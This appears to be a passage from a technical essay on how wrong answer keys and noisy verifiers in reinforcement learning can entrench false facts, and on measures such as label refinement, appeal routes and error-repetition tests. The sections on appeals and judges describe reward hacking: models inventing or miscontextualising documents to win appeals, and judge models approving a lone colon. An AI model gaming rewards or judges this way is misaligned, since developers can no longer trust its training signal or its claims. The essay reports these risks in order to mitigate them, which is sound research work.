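FPR is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and J is Youden's index, the share of correct answers it accepts minus FPR. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. An accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. Correct answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

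The forward correction needs only the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. Cai and colleagues estimate this share during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough, and with real verifiers the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points on mathematics. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming.

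These gains depend on the errors being random. Suppose 3% of an answer key's entries are wrong, and the developer corrects for this as if the verifier made random mistakes 3% of the time in each direction. The corrected reward is about 1.03 for an accepted answer and −0.03 for a rejected one. The false year still earns 1.03 and the true one −0.03, because the correction rescales the rewards on every question identically.

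El Mansouri and colleagues allow each question to have its own error rates. On the bridge question, if the model only ever answers 1931 or 1913, FPR is 1 and J is −1, and the formula correctly gives 0 for the false year and 1 for the true one. But a developer who knew these rates would already know that the entry was wrong and could correct it.

This explains why the forward correction failed in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi report that re-verifying the labels was the only remedy for wrong references.

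*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses only the rejections that a verifier can make with high confidence, so it needs no error rates. This suits a verifier that accepts too many wrong answers. But if the stored answer is 1913 and the correct one is 1931, the verifier will reject 1931 with high confidence. The false year would no longer earn a direct reward, but penalizing 1931 shifts probability to other answers, and the most likely of these is 1913.

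### Letting the model overrule the answer key

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues let the model correct the answer key during training. Their method, online label refinement, records the model's most common answer to each question on every pass through the data. After about five passes, it replaces the stored answer with the model's most common one if two conditions hold:

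- The share of rollouts giving the most common answer has been rising, measured by the slope of a line fitted to its history.
- The current most common answer is also the one that has led most often in earlier passes.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on 800 mathematics problems with 10% to 90% of the labels wrong. The method added an average of 3.6 points across these noise levels and six mathematics tests when the wrong labels were inactive, and 3.9 when they were active, meaning the model sometimes gave the false answer. With half of the labels wrong and active, the method raised the score from 35.5% to 41.9%, and more than 90% of the answers it selected were correct. With 90% wrong and active, the score was 25.1%, barely above the untrained model's 24.8%.

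The method would probably leave the bridge error in place. The model at first answers 1931 most of the time, but the early passes reward 1913, so the share of 1931 answers falls and the first condition fails. Correctly labelled entries can help the model overcome a wrong label on a mathematics problem, but they are little help with an isolated date.

Popular misconceptions are a greater danger, because the method could replace a correct label with a false one. Suppose the question is which planet is hottest, the reference correctly gives Venus, and the model usually answers Mercury. If some rollouts give Venus, the reward makes that answer more common, so Mercury's share falls and the label is safe. But if the model almost never gives Venus, the label has almost no effect. Mercury's share may then rise just because training makes the model's answers less varied, and once both conditions hold,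 Mercury becomes the new label. If the reference had given Mercury from the start, the model's usual answer would match it and the method would find nothing to correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods without an outside signal can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

A safer use of the same information would be to record the model's most common answers before training and send strong disagreements with the key to human checkers. Some evidence suggests that the choice of what to check matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models trained mostly on their own majority answers. In that study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers targeted the problems, but not if they picked them at random.

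### Weighting a verdict by its evidence

A verifier can also reach a verdict without properly using its evidence, for example because a claim merely sounds plausible. *FARCA* gives such verdicts less weight. It scores each atomic claim from −1, for contradicted, to +1, for supported, then removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and scores the claim again. If Δ is the size of the change, the weight is

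w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16) / 0.2))

A large change means the verdict depended on that sentence. In a pilot test with three verifiers, verdicts that depended more on the key sentence agreed more often with human judgments. FARCA also applies each verdict only to the words that express the claim, so one false statement doesn't lower the score of a true one beside it.

The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages as evidence. On four tests of factual accuracy, FARCA beat the strongest earlier method by an average of 1.75 points with Qwen and 2.21 with Llama. Setting every weight to 1 lowered the Qwen model's average from 25.4 to 24.4, so the weighting contributed about a point.

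The weighting can also favour a false statement in the evidence. Suppose one sentence in an article wrongly says the bridge opened in 1913. If that claim's score falls from +0.9 to 0 when FARCA removes the sentence, the claim gets a weight of 0.98. A true claim supported by three sentences might fall only from +0.9 to +0.8 when FARCA removes one of them, which gives a weight of 0.43. An error that appears once can therefore influence training more than a fact that appears several times. This follows from the formula, but the researchers did not test it.

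### Rewards based on the model's own knowledge

Another approach is to stop consulting a reference during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a Baidu study first released in September 2025, rewards a model for expressing what it already knows. But before training, the researchers still use a Wikipedia copy from 16 July 2025 to decide which of the model's claims count as knowledge.

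The reward uses a checklist of claims that Wikipedia supports, drawn from eight sampled answers to each question. The supported and refuted claims also train a small model that scores truthfulness without looking anything up. Training then takes less computation, but errors in Wikipedia affect it in two ways. If Wikipedia gives 1913 as the opening year of a bridge that opened in 1931, the wrong year goes onto the checklist and the right one becomes an example of a falsehood for the small model.

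The false date is also harder to remove from this system than from a verifier that reads articles. If an editor corrects Wikipedia, the correction has no effect until the developer rebuilds the checklist and retrains the small model. And no one can inspect the small model to see which article led it to reject 1931.

Without an outside reference, the model's own outputs determine what counts as correct. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested a reward based on the model's confidence in its answers, and the average mathematics score fell from 24.8% to 20.6%. In the same comparison, rewarding agreement with the majority of rollouts brought the score to 36.9%. But Gupta and Joshi describe a longer run of majority voting in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 updates. The average reward kept rising during that run, so someone looking only at the reward would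 have thought the model was improving.

### Requiring independent origins

None of these methods gives a claim more credit for having independent support. A developer could add this by grouping copied sources first, as described for the reference corpus, and then scoring each claim by the number of separate origins behind it:

| Evidence for the claim | Proposed reward |
|---|---|
| At least two independent origins support it and none contradicts it | Full |
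| Only one origin supports it and none contradicts it | Small |
| Independent origins disagree | Leave the claim out |

If each of two references is wrong about 2% of facts, and the second repeats a tenth of the first one's errors, both give the same false answer to only 0.2% of questions. The rule would also leave out the bridge's date if the verifier found both the encyclopedia and the old newspaper, but if it found only the encyclopedia and its copies, the answer 1913 would earn the small reward.

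If the developer reduces the reward for a claim with a single origin to, say, 0.2 points, standard GRPO would undo the reduction when it divides by the standard deviation, so the developer has to multiply the advantage by 0.2 after this step. If two of eight rollouts contain 1913, the advantage of each then falls from +1.73 to +0.35. Long training could still entrench the error, though more slowly. Giving such claims no reward would prevent this, but it would also remove many obscure facts from training.

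People could get around the rule by publishing a claim on two sites that seem unrelated. A model writing long answers could also get more reward by choosing famous subjects over obscure ones. Using several AI judges would not solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes. Nobody has yet tested the rule in training.

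### An appeal route

Cai and colleagues' appeals mechanism can recover a correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejected, such as 12/36 when the key says 1/3, but it cannot establish that the key itself is wrong. A fuller appeal route would give a model credit for contradicting the reference if it produced primary evidence, such as a town record of the bridge's opening.

The credit has to be larger than the reward for agreeing, or a model that knows what the reference says would have no reason to appeal. Suppose agreement earns 1 point, a successful appeal earns 2 and a failed one costs 2. If the chance of success is p, appealing pays when

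2p − 2(1 − p) > 1

or when p is above 75%. A larger penalty for failure would discourage weak appeals, but also some good ones.

A model could learn to win appeals without being right. It might invent a document, quote a real one out of context or cite a newspaper that announced an opening date that later changed. If a language model decides the appeals, the model in training might also learn wording that gets them approved regardless of the evidence. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers got judge models to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

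To make cheating harder, the model should only be able to cite documents in a fixed archive that it can't edit. A separate program would retrieve the document, check that it predates the reference's claim and pass promising cases to a person. A successful appeal should suspend the stored answer for every rollout until that person has decided.

Developers should probably open the appeal route late in training. While the model is much less accurate than the reference, most disagreements between them come from the model's mistakes, so most early appeals would waste the checkers' time. Appeals would also do little to correct a reference error the model has already learned, because the model's answer would match the reference.

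### Testing whether the model repeats known errors

A developer can test whether a reward is entrenching errors by asking the model about facts that the reference has wrong. Corrections that editors make after the snapshot date are a convenient source of questions. The developer would confirm each correction independently, keep the questions secret from the training team, and ask the model the same questions before and after training.

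Suppose the test has 200 such errors, and the model gives the false answer to 20 of them (10%) before training and 70 (35%) afterwards. This would be strong evidence of harm even if accuracy on ordinary tests had improved. A second set of 200 similar facts that are correct in the reference would show whether the model had simply become less accurate about obscure subjects.

The count of repeated errors can mislead on its own. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question repeats no errors, so the developer should also report the numbers of true answers and refusals. A team that sees the questions could pass by correcting only the 200 entries they cover, leaving thousands of similar errors in the reference. Using fresh questions for each training run would prevent this.

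The test also contains only errors that somebody noticed. The errors that go unnoticed longest may be the ones that both models and people find most believable, so the true rate of repetition could be higher. Even if a model repeated none of 100 randomly chosen known errors, it could still repeat up to about 3% of errors of that kind.

### How many entries to audit

The same arithmetic applies to an audit of the answer key before training. If a share e of the entries is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen entries contain no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest error rate that a clean audit can't rule out with 95% confidence:

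e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 entries with no errors, the limit is 0.99%. To reach a limit of 0.1%, a team would have to check about 3,000 entries and find no errors. Finding one error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and finding three raises it to about 2.6%. If 2% of the entries were wrong, an audit of 300 would find six errors on average and would find none only about once in 400 audits.

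The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If they miss one in five, the limit for a clean audit of 300 rises to about 1.24%. Auditors who check the key against the encyclopedia it came from will miss nearly every error that matters here, so they need other sources.

A good overall result can also hide a high error rate in one subject. Suppose a key has 20,000 entries, 200 of which are about small-town bridges, and 60 of those 200 are wrong. These errors make up only 0.3% of the key, so a random audit of 300 entries has a 41% chance of missing all of them. The audit would include three bridge entries on average, and even if all three were correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for bridges would be 63%.

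Checking 59 random entries from each subject would lower that subject's limit to 5% if all of them were correct. Ten subjects would require 590 checks, or about 98 hours of work at ten minutes each. A company could manage that, but not every research group could. The team also has to choose subjects narrow enough to separate the bridges from, say, the capitals of Europe.

### An order of work for a training team

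The order of these measures matters because some have to happen before the first update. Once the true answer has almost disappeared from a model's rollouts, correcting the label does little, because there are few correct rollouts left to reinforce.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Audit random entries from each subject against outside sources. | The statistics are standard, but nobody has tested whether such audits prevent entrenched errors. |
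| 2. Ask the untrained model each question many times, and have people check entries where a strong majority disagrees with the key. | Correcting labels improved accuracy in experiments. Choosing them this way is untested for facts. |
| 3. Correct the errors found, and leave disputed facts out for every possible answer. | Correction is tested. Leaving out disputed facts is untested. |
| 4. Score abstention between a correct and a wrong answer. | Tested. It reduces guessing but doesn't protect against errors in the reference. |
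| 5. Measure the verifier's own mistakes, then reweight unreliable verdicts or correct for random errors. | Tested, with modest gains. It doesn't correct a false reference. |
| 6. Reduce the advantage for claims with a single origin. | Untested. |
| 7. Late in training, let the model appeal with primary evidence. | Untested. |
| 8. Test for repeated reference errors at regular intervals, and return to an earlier version of the model if they increase. | Untested. |

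A small team should start with steps 2 and 3. Re-verifying labels is the only measure here that experiments have shown to work against wrong answer keys, and the model's disagreements are an easy way to choose which labels to check. Step 8 should come next, even if the test has only 100 questions, because the other measures can all seem to work while the model learns the reference's mistakes.
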